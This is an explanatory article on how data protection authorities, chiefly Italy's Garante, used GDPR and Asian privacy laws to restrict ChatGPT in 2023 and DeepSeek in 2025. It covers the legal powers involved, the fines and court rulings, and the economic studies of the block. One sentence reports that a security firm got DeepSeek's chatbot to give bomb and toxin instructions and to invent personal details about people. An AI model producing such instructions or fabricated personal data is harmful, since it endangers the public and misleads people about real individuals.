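# Data protection law as governments' first response to sudden AI releases

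## What data protection law lets a regulator do

Data protection law governs how organisations collect, use, store and share information about identifiable people. In most countries with such a law, an independent public body called the data protection authority enforces it. Since 2023 these authorities have often been the first to take binding action when a foreign AI model becomes widely used in a country before regulators there have dealt with its maker. Italy's authority, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI, in 2023 and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. South Korea's authority inspected DeepSeek, Japan's issued a notice to the public, and several governments barred the app from their own officials' devices. These responses bind very different parties, mostly because they rest on different legal powers.

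Both Italian orders rest on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally titled *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It has applied since 2018 and was not written with chatbots of this kind in mind.

### Personal data and the controller

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The information need not be secret or sensitive. An email address counts, and so does a detail that identifies someone only when combined with other details. The organisation responsible for the data is the controller, which "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means" of using them. A cloud company that only stores data on a controller's instructions is a processor and has lighter duties.

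A woman in Bologna might open a chatbot's app on her phone and type, "My husband Marco started lithium in March. Can he drink wine?" The app sends her message to the maker's servers, where the model computes a reply. The app also sends her account details and technical information that it collects automatically. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports that the South Korean authority found DeepSeek had passed device, network and app information to other firms, along with the text that users typed.

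The maker in this example now holds a question tied to an account and a phone. The question also contains health information about a second person, who may never have used the app, and the GDPR sets stricter conditions for health data than for most other kinds. The maker is the controller because it decided to collect the question and decides what happens to it next, such as storing it or using it to train later models.

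A controller needs a legal ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must explain those uses clearly, keep the data secure, and meet further conditions before sending it out of Europe. A regulator can enforce all of these duties against a chatbot company, but none of them covers whether the chatbot's advice, for example on combining lithium and wine, is sound.

### Reaching a company with no office in Europe

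The GDPR applies first of all to companies with an "establishment" in the EU. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities coordinate, interprets that word broadly in its *Guidelines 3/2018 on the territorial scope of the GDPR* (2019). A single employee or agent can be enough, if that person works there with some stability and the company's use of data is connected with that work. Merely having a website that people in the EU can open is not enough.

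Under Article 3(2), the law may still apply to a company without any such presence. Point (a) covers offering goods or services to people in the EU, whether or not they pay, and point (b) covers monitoring their behaviour there. Both depend on where the person is, so the law can protect an American tourist in Rome but may not protect an Italian living in Taipei.

The difficult part of point (a) is proving an offer. The EDPB requires evidence that the company intended to serve people in the EU, and having handled their data is not enough. Signs of intention include prices in euros, the use of a member state's language, advertising aimed at a European country, a domain name such as ".de", or a mention of European customers. In one of its examples, a Turkish website that prints photo albums is clearly covered because it takes euros, works in four EU languages and delivers to several EU countries.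 An American news app aimed only at the US market, with prices only in dollars, is not covered when a subscriber opens it on holiday in Europe.

A free chatbot released worldwide all at once falls somewhere between the two, because it delivers nothing to a street address and may charge nobody. An interface in Italian or a subscription price in euros would count as evidence of an offer. A listing in a country's app store looks like similar evidence, although the EDPB's list does not mention app stores. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had not entered the Italian market, did not intend to, and was outside the GDPR. Romano's *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* summarises the Garante's answer as resting on the handling of Italian citizens' data. That alone would not meet the EDPB's test, because citizenship is irrelevant and the regulator must also show an offer.

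Once Article 3(2) applies, the company must appoint an EU representative under Article 27, with narrow exceptions for occasional low-risk uses and for public bodies. The representative acts under a written mandate and serves as a contact for regulators. An authority can address orders and fines for the company to the representative, but the company remains liable for them. Failing to appoint a representative is itself a violation, and a regulator can establish it quickly by reading the company's privacy policy, which must name the representative.

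The lack of an EU office also changes which regulator may act. Article 55 makes each national authority competent on its own territory. If a company has an EU establishment and operates across borders, Article 56 gives the lead to one authority, normally the one in the country of the company's main establishment, and the others work through it. The EDPB confirms that a company with no EU establishment cannot benefit from this arrangement, known as the one-stop shop, and that appointing a representative does not create an establishment. Such a company therefore deals with each national authority separately, and any of them can restrict the service in its own country without waiting for the others.

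OpenAI had no lead authority in the EU when Italy's Garante acted in 2023. Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the company's lead authority on 15 February 2024 because of its new Irish subsidiary, according to Mondaq's *AI ChatGPT and the EDPB regulatory insights from taskforce report*. Several other authorities still had older investigations open at the time.

### From a letter to a fine

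Article 58 of the GDPR lists the powers that every data protection authority in the EU must have. In a case against a new chatbot, regulators tend to use them in order of increasing severity, though the article does not require this.

A regulator usually starts by ordering the company or its representative to provide information. It may demand anything it needs for its tasks, even if it does not suspect a breach. In a typical letter, the Garante asked DeepSeek what types of data it collected, from which sources, for what purposes and on what legal ground, whether its servers were in China, and what information it had used in training. Article 31 also obliges companies to cooperate, and Romano reports that the Garante treated DeepSeek's vague reply as a breach of that duty.

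The authority can also audit the company, obtain access to the personal data it holds, and enter its premises to examine equipment. Article 58 again requires no prior proof of wrongdoing, but entry must follow EU or national procedural law. The power of entry is of little use when a company's offices and servers are all on another continent, so the regulator then works from correspondence, the published privacy policy and its own tests of the app.

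The most important power for sudden releases is in Article 58(2)(f), which lets a regulator impose "a temporary or definitive limitation including a ban on processing", where processing means almost anything done with data. Such an order formally restricts only the use of data, but a chatbot that runs on its maker's servers cannot answer a question without receiving it. An order to stop processing the data of people in Italy therefore amounts to an order to stop offering the chatbot there.

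Article 58 of the GDPR allows a warning when planned processing is "likely to infringe" the regulation and a reprimand when processing has already infringed it, but its clause on limiting processing contains neither condition. Article 58(4) still requires due process and an effective remedy in court, and a recital (the explanatory text printed before the articles) calls for measures that are necessary and proportionate. A regulator will therefore want at least a documented, probable breach and a reason for not waiting. A missing privacy notice or a missing representative can quickly establish the breach. Regulators can also take milder measures, such as ordering compliance by a set date or suspending data flows to a particular country.

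A fine needs the most. The authority must establish an actual infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice held in the *Deutsche Wohnen* case in December 2023 that the company must have committed it intentionally or negligently. Article 83 of the European Union's regulation sets two ceilings:

| Type of breach | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|
| Organisational duties, such as appointing a representative, cooperating with the regulator or securing data | €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover |
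| Basic principles, legal grounds, people's rights, transfers abroad, or disobeying a regulator's order | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover |

The fixed sums matter for a young company with little revenue, but they are hard to collect if the company has no assets in Europe. The regulator then depends on the company's willingness to pay or on help from a foreign state, and in 2019 the EDPB described new mechanisms for that kind of cooperation as still under consideration. A company with no European office is therefore unusually hard to fine, even though a single national regulator can restrict it unusually easily.

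### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act does not say whether it applies to companies abroad, so the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) issued a guideline on this in April 2024. The PIPC considers whether a foreign company offers goods or services to people in Korea, whether its activities affect them, and whether it has an establishment in the country, according to the law firm Kim & Chang in the Korean chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026).

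The PIPC can demand documents when it suspects a violation or receives a complaint, and can enter a company's offices if the company does not hand them over. It also has a milder procedure under Article 63-2 of the *Personal Information Protection Act* (2023, translated by the Korea Legislation Research Institute), which lets it inspect a company whose data it considers especially exposed before any violation has come to light. If it finds a violation, it recommends corrections, and the company has ten days to say whether it accepts. An accepted recommendation has the force of a formal corrective order. If the company refuses, the PIPC can open a full inspection. DeepSeek received such a recommendation in April 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

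A corrective order can temporarily suspend the use of personal data. The Korean law limits these orders more than the European law does, since the PIPC may issue them only to someone who "violates this Act". Penalties can reach 3% of total sales. Since 11 September 2026, the ceiling has been 10% for the most serious cases, which Shin & Kim, another Korean law firm, describes as intentional or grossly negligent violations repeated within three years, or serious incidents affecting at least 10 million people.

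These powers are still weaker against companies based abroad. In July 2024 the PIPC imposed a penalty of about 2 billion won on a Chinese e-commerce company, partly for sending customers' data abroad without their consent. But in November 2025 the operator of an online wiki refused to hand over materials, arguing that Korean law did not apply to it because its headquarters were overseas. According to Chambers, the PIPC could only refer the operator to law enforcement.

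Article 171 of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information explicitly covers businesses abroad that handle information about people in Japan in connection with supplying them with goods or services. The Japanese chapter of Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, by the law firm Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, describes the powers of the country's regulator, also named the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC). The PPC can demand reports and inspect offices, then give guidance or advice, then recommend that a company end a violation. It usually issues an order only after making a recommendation. Breaking an order is a crime, and the PPC may announce the breach publicly. In most cases the PPC goes no further than guidance.

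A recommendation from Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) is not binding, but ignoring it can lead to a binding order. A public notice has even less force. In June 2023, the PPC published its interpretation of how the law applies to generative AI and asked providers and users to comply. Any obligation came from the existing data protection law, and the notice added no penalties.

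The PPC also cannot impose fines at present. An amending act of 17 July 2026 will change that by introducing a surcharge, which must take effect by 17 July 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *Amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information promulgated* (2026). The surcharge will correspond to the money the company received for the violation or for ending it, and will apply only where the harm is significant and more than 1,000 people are affected. It is therefore much better suited to the sale of customer lists than to a free chatbot. Another change, which may matter more for sudden releases, will let the PPC issue emergency orders when harm is imminent without first making a recommendation, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026).

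### Hosted services, open weights and device bans

All of these powers depend on someone holding the data. The Bologna example involves a hosted service, which people use through the maker's app, website or programming interface, so whatever they type reaches the maker's servers. DeepSeek also publishes models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machine.

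If the woman in Bologna ran the weights on her own laptop, DeepSeek would not receive her question about lithium and would not be its controller. Probably nobody else would be either, because the GDPR does not cover purely personal or household use. If an Italian company ran the same weights on its own servers and sold access, that company would be the controller, with an office that the Garante's inspectors could visit. An order against DeepSeek's hosted service would not affect either use. It is a separate and disputed question whether the weights themselves contain personal data from the training text.

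A government can bar an app from its own equipment and networks without a breach of data protection law or a finding about personal data, because it is acting much as an employer does. NASA, the US space agency, blocked DeepSeek from its systems and its employees' devices. Romano lists that step alongside the South Korean suspension, as part of one wave of restrictions that followed Italy's. The motives overlapped, but the legal effects differed. NASA's rule bound its staff at work and left them free to use the app on their own phones at home, while the Garante's order bound DeepSeek itself, for the benefit of everyone in Italy.

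## 2023: Italy stops ChatGPT and sets the pattern

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview" and, by its own account, did not expect it to become a major consumer service. The company had no office in the EU. In February 2023, after the chatbot had become popular, OpenAI began selling a subscription called ChatGPT Plus.

On 20 March 2023 a software bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their credit cards. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day and wrote to everyone the bug might have affected, including 440 people in Italy. The Garante learned of the bug from the press and opened an inquiry on its own initiative, according to the decision that ended the inquiry, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

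### The order of 30 March

Ten days after the bug, the Garante provisionally barred OpenAI from using the personal data of people in Italy, relying on Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR. The bug prompted the inquiry, but the four main concerns behind the order were much broader.

The Garante objected that OpenAI did not properly tell people what it did with their data. The company's privacy policy existed only in English, and the sign-up process did not show it before people entered their details. The policy covered only ChatGPT's users, although OpenAI had trained the model on web pages that mentioned many other people. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no legal ground for using personal data in training. It noted that some of ChatGPT's statements were false and treated this as inaccurate use of personal data, although how far the duty of accuracy applies to a model is disputed. OpenAI's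 terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but the company did not check anyone's age, so children could receive unsuitable answers.

The Garante normally decides through a four-member board, but this time its president, Pasquale Stanzione, acted alone under an emergency rule. Il Foglio (2023) explained that the order would lapse unless the board confirmed it within a month, and the board did so on 8 April. The newspaper also remarked that the order had reminded the public that Europe already had rules for AI in its data protection law.

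The order gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done to comply. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy and told the Garante it was willing to cooperate, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory.

### Nine conditions

OpenAI offered on 3 April to meet the Garante, and OpenAI executives spoke to the regulator's board by video two days later. The company then asked the Garante to lift its order. The Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and agreed to suspend the order once OpenAI had met the first seven.

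| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining training to users and non-users | 30 April | Published a privacy policy and a help page on training |
| A way for anyone in Italy to object to the use of their data from other sources | 30 April | Added a web form for people in Europe |
| A way to correct false personal details, or erase them if correction was impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests by email or form, and said it was still researching correction |
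| A link to the notice before sign-up, and at the next visit for existing users | 30 April | Put links on the home, log-in and sign-up pages, and showed existing users a pop-up window |
| Consent or "legitimate interest" as the ground for training on users' data, instead of contract | 30 April | Chose legitimate interest |
| A way for users to keep their chats out of training | 30 April | Added an opt-out form |
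| An age gate based on the age that users declare | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth, refused under-13s, and had older children confirm a parent's consent |
| A plan for real age checks | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Chose an outside company, Yoti, to run the checks |
| A mass-media information campaign, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Gave a newspaper interview and bought space in two papers without agreeing the content |

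The Garante let OpenAI choose between consent and "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that allows a company to use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after four weeks. The Garante had obtained concrete changes very quickly for a data protection case, though most concerned the service around the model. None of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or withdraw the model. The condition on correction came closest to the model's behaviour, and OpenAI could not fully meet it. In November 2023 OpenAI told the Garante that it corrected errors where it could, for example by further training, and otherwise kept the personal information out of ChatGPT's answers altogether.

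The later conditions caused more friction. The Garante strongly objected to OpenAI's newspaper campaign, which it had not approved and thought unlikely to reach enough people. It also refused to let OpenAI use the regulator's logo. For age checks, Yoti offered to estimate a user's age from a selfie, with an average error of 1.79 years, or to read it from an identity document. It later added a credit card check. Yoti would pass OpenAI only the result and a session number.

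It is hard to establish how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the order with the privacy notice, the opt-out and the age checks, and argues that pressure from European regulators also helped lead OpenAI and other AI companies to set up a European presence. The argument about a European presence is weaker for OpenAI, which had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March, six days before the order. The timing gives much better support to the claim about the specific tools, most of which appeared within the Garante's deadlines.

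### What the block cost

OpenAI cut off Italy overnight but left neighbouring countries connected, which gave economists a natural experiment. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they could compare how behaviour changed in Italy with how it changed elsewhere over the same days.

The best-known result came within weeks, when Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France.

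That figure covers only "releases", finished versions of software that others can install. On a typical day about 2.4% of the users in the sample published one, and the block cut that by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of activity showed no statistically significant change. The researchers also found no effect among users whose profiles named no employer or other organisation.

In June 2024 the same two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which did not reproduce the main result. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and measured the four working days after the block against the same days one week earlier. Experienced developers' overall output did not change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers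 were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two business days, and the quality of their work rose. One explanation is that beginners lose time to ChatGPT's wrong answers because they are slow to notice them.

By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study of the same block, estimated that Italian developers' productivity fell by 8.7% immediately after it. These conflicting estimates leave it unclear whether the block helped or hurt programmers. The two papers by Kreitmeir and Raschky also cover only a few days around Easter and only activity on public GitHub projects, and programmers could still use alternatives such as GitHub Copilot, Claude and Bard.

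Some people also got around the block. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a connection appear to come from another country, and the 2023 paper found a significant rise in Google searches for VPNs and in the use of Tor, an anonymity network. The 2024 paper calls its evidence of this tentative. *Beyond Code* also shows that VPN searches in Italy rose during the block and returned to normal afterwards. Searches do not prove that people used VPNs, but any evasion would lead the studies to underestimate the block's effects. It would also weaken the protection for users, because anyone who reached ChatGPT through a VPN still sent OpenAI whatever they typed.

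Investors seem to have reacted more strongly than programmers. In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues compared the share returns of Italian firms with those of matched firms elsewhere in Europe. Italian firms with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a summary by Mirova, an asset manager. (The estimate for programmers happens to be the same.) Analysts in Italy also issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firms, and the gap between buying and selling prices for shares widened.

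Losing one chatbot for four weeks seems unlikely to have cost a company that much. Share prices reflect expectations, so part of the fall may have come from fear that Italy would restrict AI again. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, concentrates on the analysts. Their reports showed fewer signs of AI-written text during the ban, which is closer to a direct effect of losing the tool.

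In *A cautionary tale* (2023), an article from Washington University in St. Louis, Bertomeu complained that the Garante had acted without consulting anyone affected or weighing costs against benefits. The first complaint is accurate, but an emergency order signed by one person leaves little room for consultation. The studies also measure only the costs of the block, and a full assessment would have to value the notices, opt-outs and age gate it produced.

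### Other regulators

No other European authority blocked ChatGPT. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations that spring. The Polish investigation followed a security researcher's complaint that ChatGPT had invented details of his biography. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate the investigations because OpenAI still had no lead authority.

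The task force reported in May 2024 but offered only "preliminary views" because the investigations were still under way. By March 2026 no authority except the Garante had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch period, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Its commentary suggests that several of the national cases may have been absorbed or frozen because of OpenAI's new Irish establishment.

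In June 2023 Japan's regulator, the PPC, warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive information, such as medical histories, without people's consent, and told it to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for. It imposed no penalty but said it could take further steps if it had more concerns.

South Korea's PIPC focused on the March bug, which had exposed the data of 687 users in the country. In July 2023 it fined OpenAI 3.6 million won (less than $3,000 at the time) for failing to report the leak within 24 hours. The same bug had started the inquiry that led to ChatGPT becoming unavailable throughout Italy, so the outcomes differed far more because of the regulators' choices and powers than because of the harm the bug caused.

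### The fine and the court

The Garante's inquiry continued after ChatGPT returned. OpenAI told the regulator that over 99% of the data for the first stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, and that it could not exclude personal information in advance. The Garante notified the company of its alleged breaches in January 2024 and announced a €15 million fine on 20 December 2024.

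In its decision, the Garante found five breaches. OpenAI had not told the Garante about the bug, could not prove that it had identified a legal ground before it began training, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks at launch. It had also failed to run the information campaign as ordered, so the Garante required a second one, lasting six months, across Italian media. None of the five breaches concerned inaccurate answers, which the Garante had raised as a concern in March 2023.

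OpenAI answered that the GDPR did not apply to it until people in the EU began using ChatGPT as a service. But by its own account, it finished the first draft of its legal assessment on 24 February 2023, almost three months after the release. It had reported the bug to Ireland's regulator, assuming in good faith that the Garante would hear of it from there. The Cross-Border Data Forum's commentary describes the breaches as hard to contest but questions whether the fine was proportionate, because it was close to the €20 million imposed on Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance.

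OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In March 2025 a judge in Rome suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the whole decision because the Garante was no longer the competent authority when it imposed the fine. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law.

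The GDPR has no express rule for what happens when a company acquires its first EU establishment in the middle of a case. The court relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, under which a pending case passes to the authority in the country of the new establishment unless another authority has already taken a final decision. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the Garante adopted its decision.

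The Garante had anticipated this problem. It sent Ireland the papers on breaches it considered ongoing and kept those on breaches it considered finished before February 2024. The court rejected that division because the EDPB's opinion says only that such cases "mainly" involve ongoing breaches, which does not exclude finished ones. The court added that sorting breaches this way would force a court to examine the merits before it knew which authority was competent.

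Lawyers disagree about what happens to the accusations now. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, presumes that Ireland's regulator will take them up. The commentary *Establish, Then Escape* doubts that it can, because the regulator's authority comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, which did not exist when the conduct took place. If that is right, nobody can punish the breaches, and a company facing a fine could escape it by opening an office in time. The Court of Justice may have to settle the question. When the ruling came out, the Garante had not decided whether to appeal, and in June 2026 ADVANT Nctm described the Italian case as closed "for now".

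The ruling did not affect the 2023 block, because OpenAI's lawsuit concerned only the later decision. The court noted that Article 66 of the GDPR lets a national authority take urgent provisional measures even when another authority leads the case, but it found that the fine was not urgent. A quick, temporary restriction therefore has a stronger legal basis than a fine that takes 20 months to prepare.

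### What regulators had ready by January 2025

When DeepSeek's app spread through Europe in January 2025, the Garante's fine against OpenAI was only weeks old, and the court had not yet weakened it. The Garante's staff had already gone through the whole procedure once, from press reports to an emergency order to negotiated conditions. They also had a list of questions that applied to almost any chatbot, covering the sources of training data, the legal basis for using them, the information given to the public, and the protection of children.

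Ireland's regulator had also got results, without issuing a fine. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts, and the pause lasted nearly a year. That August the regulator asked the Irish High Court to stop X from using public posts to train the chatbot Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. In December the EDPB adopted an opinion on how data protection law applies to training and deploying AI models, the first such framework for the whole EU.

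All of these remedies depended on the company wanting to stay in Europe and being willing to negotiate. OpenAI wrote to the Garante within four days of the order against it, whereas DeepSeek later replied that European law did not apply to it.

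## January 2025: DeepSeek and Italy's three-day order

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released a reasoning model called R1 on 20 January 2025. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI had introduced the best-known one, o1, a few months earlier. In its announcement, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed as well as o1 in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

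The claim was roughly right. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSeek gave scores for both models on 11 standard tests, and o1 led on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be slightly better, because companies tend to publish results that flatter them. The difference in price was far larger. Developers who built R1 into their own software paid about $2.20 for a million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), while o1 cost $60. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margins.

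DeepSeek also reported a training cost of about $5.6 million, while Western competitors typically spent hundreds of millions. Some people suspected that it had hidden the true cost, but Epoch AI found this implausible. It estimated that computing cost about $5 million for V3, the December 2024 model on which DeepSeek built R1, and about $1 million more for the reasoning training. Neither figure includes salaries or experiments. DeepSeek trained the models on Nvidia H800s, which Nvidia had modified to comply with American export controls, so R1 raised doubts about whether those controls were working.

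DeepSeek then published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. It also released six smaller models that imitate R1 and need much less hardware. Any government that later wanted to restrict R1 could act against DeepSeek's own service but could not recall copies people had already downloaded.

### From a million downloads to sixteen million

Most of the public first encountered DeepSeek through its free phone app, which came out around 10 January, before R1. By 24 January people had downloaded it more than a million times, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*. Two days later the app reached first place in Apple's App Store.

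Sensor Tower, another company that tracks apps, counted 16 million downloads in the app's first 18 days, against 9 million for ChatGPT's app over the same period after its release (The Star, *DeepSeek app holds top global spot in downloads, led by India*, 2025). Together with the Appfigures estimate, the 16 million figure suggests that most downloads came in about four days at the end of January, although the two companies may count differently. Poland's data protection authority cited a much lower 3.6 million in the first two weeks. These figures leave out people who used the chatbot only through its website.

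On Monday 27 January the app's success set off a sell-off in technology shares. Nvidia lost about 17% of its value, or $589 billion, that day. R1 had been released a week earlier, though some accounts, including *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), give that Monday as its release date.

How quick the regulators look depends on the starting date. Italy's Garante wrote to DeepSeek eight days after R1 came out but only two days after the app reached the top of Apple's chart. DeepSeek had been publishing models since November 2023, as Andrews pointed out in *How DPAs are trying to keep up with AI advances*, but it took off only when its app overtook ChatGPT's. Data protection authorities seem to have reacted to the number of users, which determines how much personal data a company collects.

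### Three days in Rome

Altroconsumo, a large Italian consumer organisation, had already examined DeepSeek's terms and complained to the Garante of serious alleged breaches of the GDPR, according to the lawyer D'Ottavio in *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January the Garante sent questions to two companies that run the service, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing, and gave them 20 days to answer. It asked about data, legal grounds and Chinese servers, and whether DeepSeek had gathered personal data from the web for training. If so, it asked how the company informed people, including those who had never signed up. In *IA* (2025), a press release from that day, the Garante mentioned a possible risk to the data of millions of people in Italy.

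The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Stanzione, the Garante's president, told reporters that he did not know whether this "was down to us or not" and that an in-depth investigation would begin once DeepSeek replied, according to ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025).

DeepSeek replied that it had removed the app from the Italian stores itself, that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, and that the GDPR did not apply to its handling of personal data. The Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the press release that announced the block, dates this reply to 30 January. The order gives 29 January and a registration number, so 29 January is probably correct.

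On 30 January the Garante checked whether people in Italy could still use DeepSeek. The app was no longer in either store, and the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it, but the website still offered the chatbot. DeepSeek was limiting new registrations, which it attributed to "large-scale malicious attacks" on its service, a reason unrelated to Italy. Existing users could log in as before.

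The Garante's board adopted the order the same day, 18 days before DeepSeek's deadline. Two years earlier, Stanzione had signed the ChatGPT order alone. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) required both companies, as soon as they received it, to stop using the personal data of people in Italy in connection with the DeepSeek service. Disobeying would be a crime under Italy's data protection code and could also bring a fine in the GDPR's higher band. Because they were foreign, the companies had 60 days to challenge the order in an Italian court.

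The Garante called this restriction "definitive", whereas its 2023 restriction on ChatGPT was provisional. In practice, "definitive" meant that the order had no expiry date. The word is a little misleading, because the board adopted the order urgently, before finishing its investigation, and reserved the right to decide differently afterwards. D'Ottavio takes the order to last until DeepSeek has fixed the problems that the investigation identifies.

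### What the Garante found

The rest of the order depended on whether the GDPR applied. The Garante considered it beyond doubt that DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, which brought the company under Article 3(2)(a). It based this on where the users were and did not mention their citizenship, so the order avoids the weakness in Romano's summary.

The Garante did not go through the EDPB's signs that a company intends to serve people in the EU. Its case had some support, because DeepSeek's app had been in the Italian stores and the company kept serving registered users through its website after the Garante wrote to it. But DeepSeek had withdrawn the app within a day, and its privacy policy existed only in English. A court could reasonably have wanted more explanation than the Garante gave.

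The Garante then found that DeepSeek had broken seven articles of the GDPR and the whole chapter on people's rights. It based the finding under Article 31, the duty to cooperate, on DeepSeek's reply, which left the main questions about its use of data unanswered. DeepSeek had replied within a day, and a company that thinks a law does not apply to it has little reason to answer detailed questions under it. But DeepSeek could have disputed the law and still supplied the facts, as OpenAI did in its Italian case.

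Articles 12 to 14 require a company to tell people clearly what it does with their data. The Garante relied on DeepSeek's published privacy policy, which was available only in English and left out some of the required information. OpenAI's policy had the same language problem in 2023. Christakis and Raj date DeepSeek's policy to 5 December 2024, before either the app or R1 came out. The order misprints the year as 2025.

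The Garante also used the same document as evidence under Article 6, on legal grounds, objecting that the policy did not match each use to a ground. This argument is less direct, because a company that has a valid ground but fails to mention it breaches the duty to inform people, not Article 6. However, the GDPR requires the company to prove that it complies, and the Garante had asked DeepSeek for its legal grounds two days earlier without getting an answer.

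Chapter III of the GDPR gives people rights over their data, including the right to see it, correct it or have it erased. The Garante reasoned that DeepSeek told people too little for them to use these rights properly. It did not cite any request that the company had refused.

The finding under Article 32, on security, is the most debatable. According to its policy, DeepSeek kept users' data in China, and the Garante treated this as a breach of the GDPR's safeguards. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, such as encryption and control over who can see the data. The Garante did not describe any fault in DeepSeek's measures or explain why the location alone made them inadequate. Presumably it was concerned about the Chinese state's access to data, a concern that Poland's authority stated explicitly a week later.

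Christakis and Raj nevertheless think Article 32 was a better choice than the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad, which other regulators used against DeepSeek. Under EDPB guidance, no "transfer" takes place when people in Europe send their data directly to a foreign company that is itself subject to the GDPR, as they do when they type a question into DeepSeek's website.

The Article 27 breach was the simplest to establish. DeepSeek had not appointed an EU representative, so the breach followed almost automatically once the Garante had decided that the GDPR applied.

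All of this evidence came from a public document, a short exchange of letters and a check of the app stores and website. The Garante could act in three days largely because it needed neither access to DeepSeek's servers nor technical knowledge of R1. In 2023 it had objected to ChatGPT's false statements and lack of age checks, but its findings against DeepSeek covered neither the chatbot's answers nor age checks.

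That week the security company Kela announced that it had got DeepSeek's chatbot to produce instructions for bombs and toxins and to invent personal information about people, according to Fortune (2025). Data protection law does little to address such instructions, but the invented personal information resembled the inaccuracy that the Garante had objected to in ChatGPT.

### The open database

On 29 January, the day DeepSeek replied to the Garante, the cloud security company Wiz announced that it had found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. Its researchers found the database within minutes. They identified about 30 public DeepSeek web addresses and checked them for less common points of entry, two of which led to the database without a password or other login.

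One table held more than a million log entries, the oldest from 6 January. They included users' chats in plain text and secret keys that programs use to connect to DeepSeek's systems. Anyone who found the database could take full control of it. Wiz's researchers warned that an attacker might also have copied passwords and files from the server, but they did not test this because they only listed what was in the database and tried no more intrusive commands. They told DeepSeek, which quickly closed the database.

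The exposure Wiz found was much better evidence of poor security than the location of DeepSeek's servers. Strangers could have read a question that someone in Italy had asked the chatbot about an illness, whatever country the server was in. The Garante did not mention the exposure in the order it adopted the next day, and its case against DeepSeek did not depend on it. In 2023, by contrast, a leak of users' data had prompted the whole inquiry into OpenAI.

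### Inquiries and warnings elsewhere in Europe

DeepSeek had no EU office and therefore no lead authority, so any national regulator could restrict the service as the Garante had. No other regulator did so in the first two weeks. They opened inquiries to question the company or examine its practices, or issued non-binding warnings to the public, and several did both.

| Country | Inquiry | Warning to the public |
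|---|---|---|
| Ireland | Wrote to DeepSeek on 29 January about its use of data from people in Ireland | None |
| France | Announced on 30 January that its AI staff were analysing the chatbot and would question the company | None |
| Belgium | Confirmed on 3 February that it had received a complaint | None |
| Netherlands | Announced an investigation on 31 January | Urged users to be careful with their own and other people's data |
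| Luxembourg | Had received no complaint by 3 February | Advised people on 3 February not to enter personal data or install the model |
| Greece | Had opened an investigation on its own initiative by 5 February | None |
| Poland | Was analysing the service by 7 February | Recommended "extreme caution" on 7 February |
| Lithuania | Was monitoring the app by 7 February | Urged people to avoid the app or think carefully before entering sensitive data |

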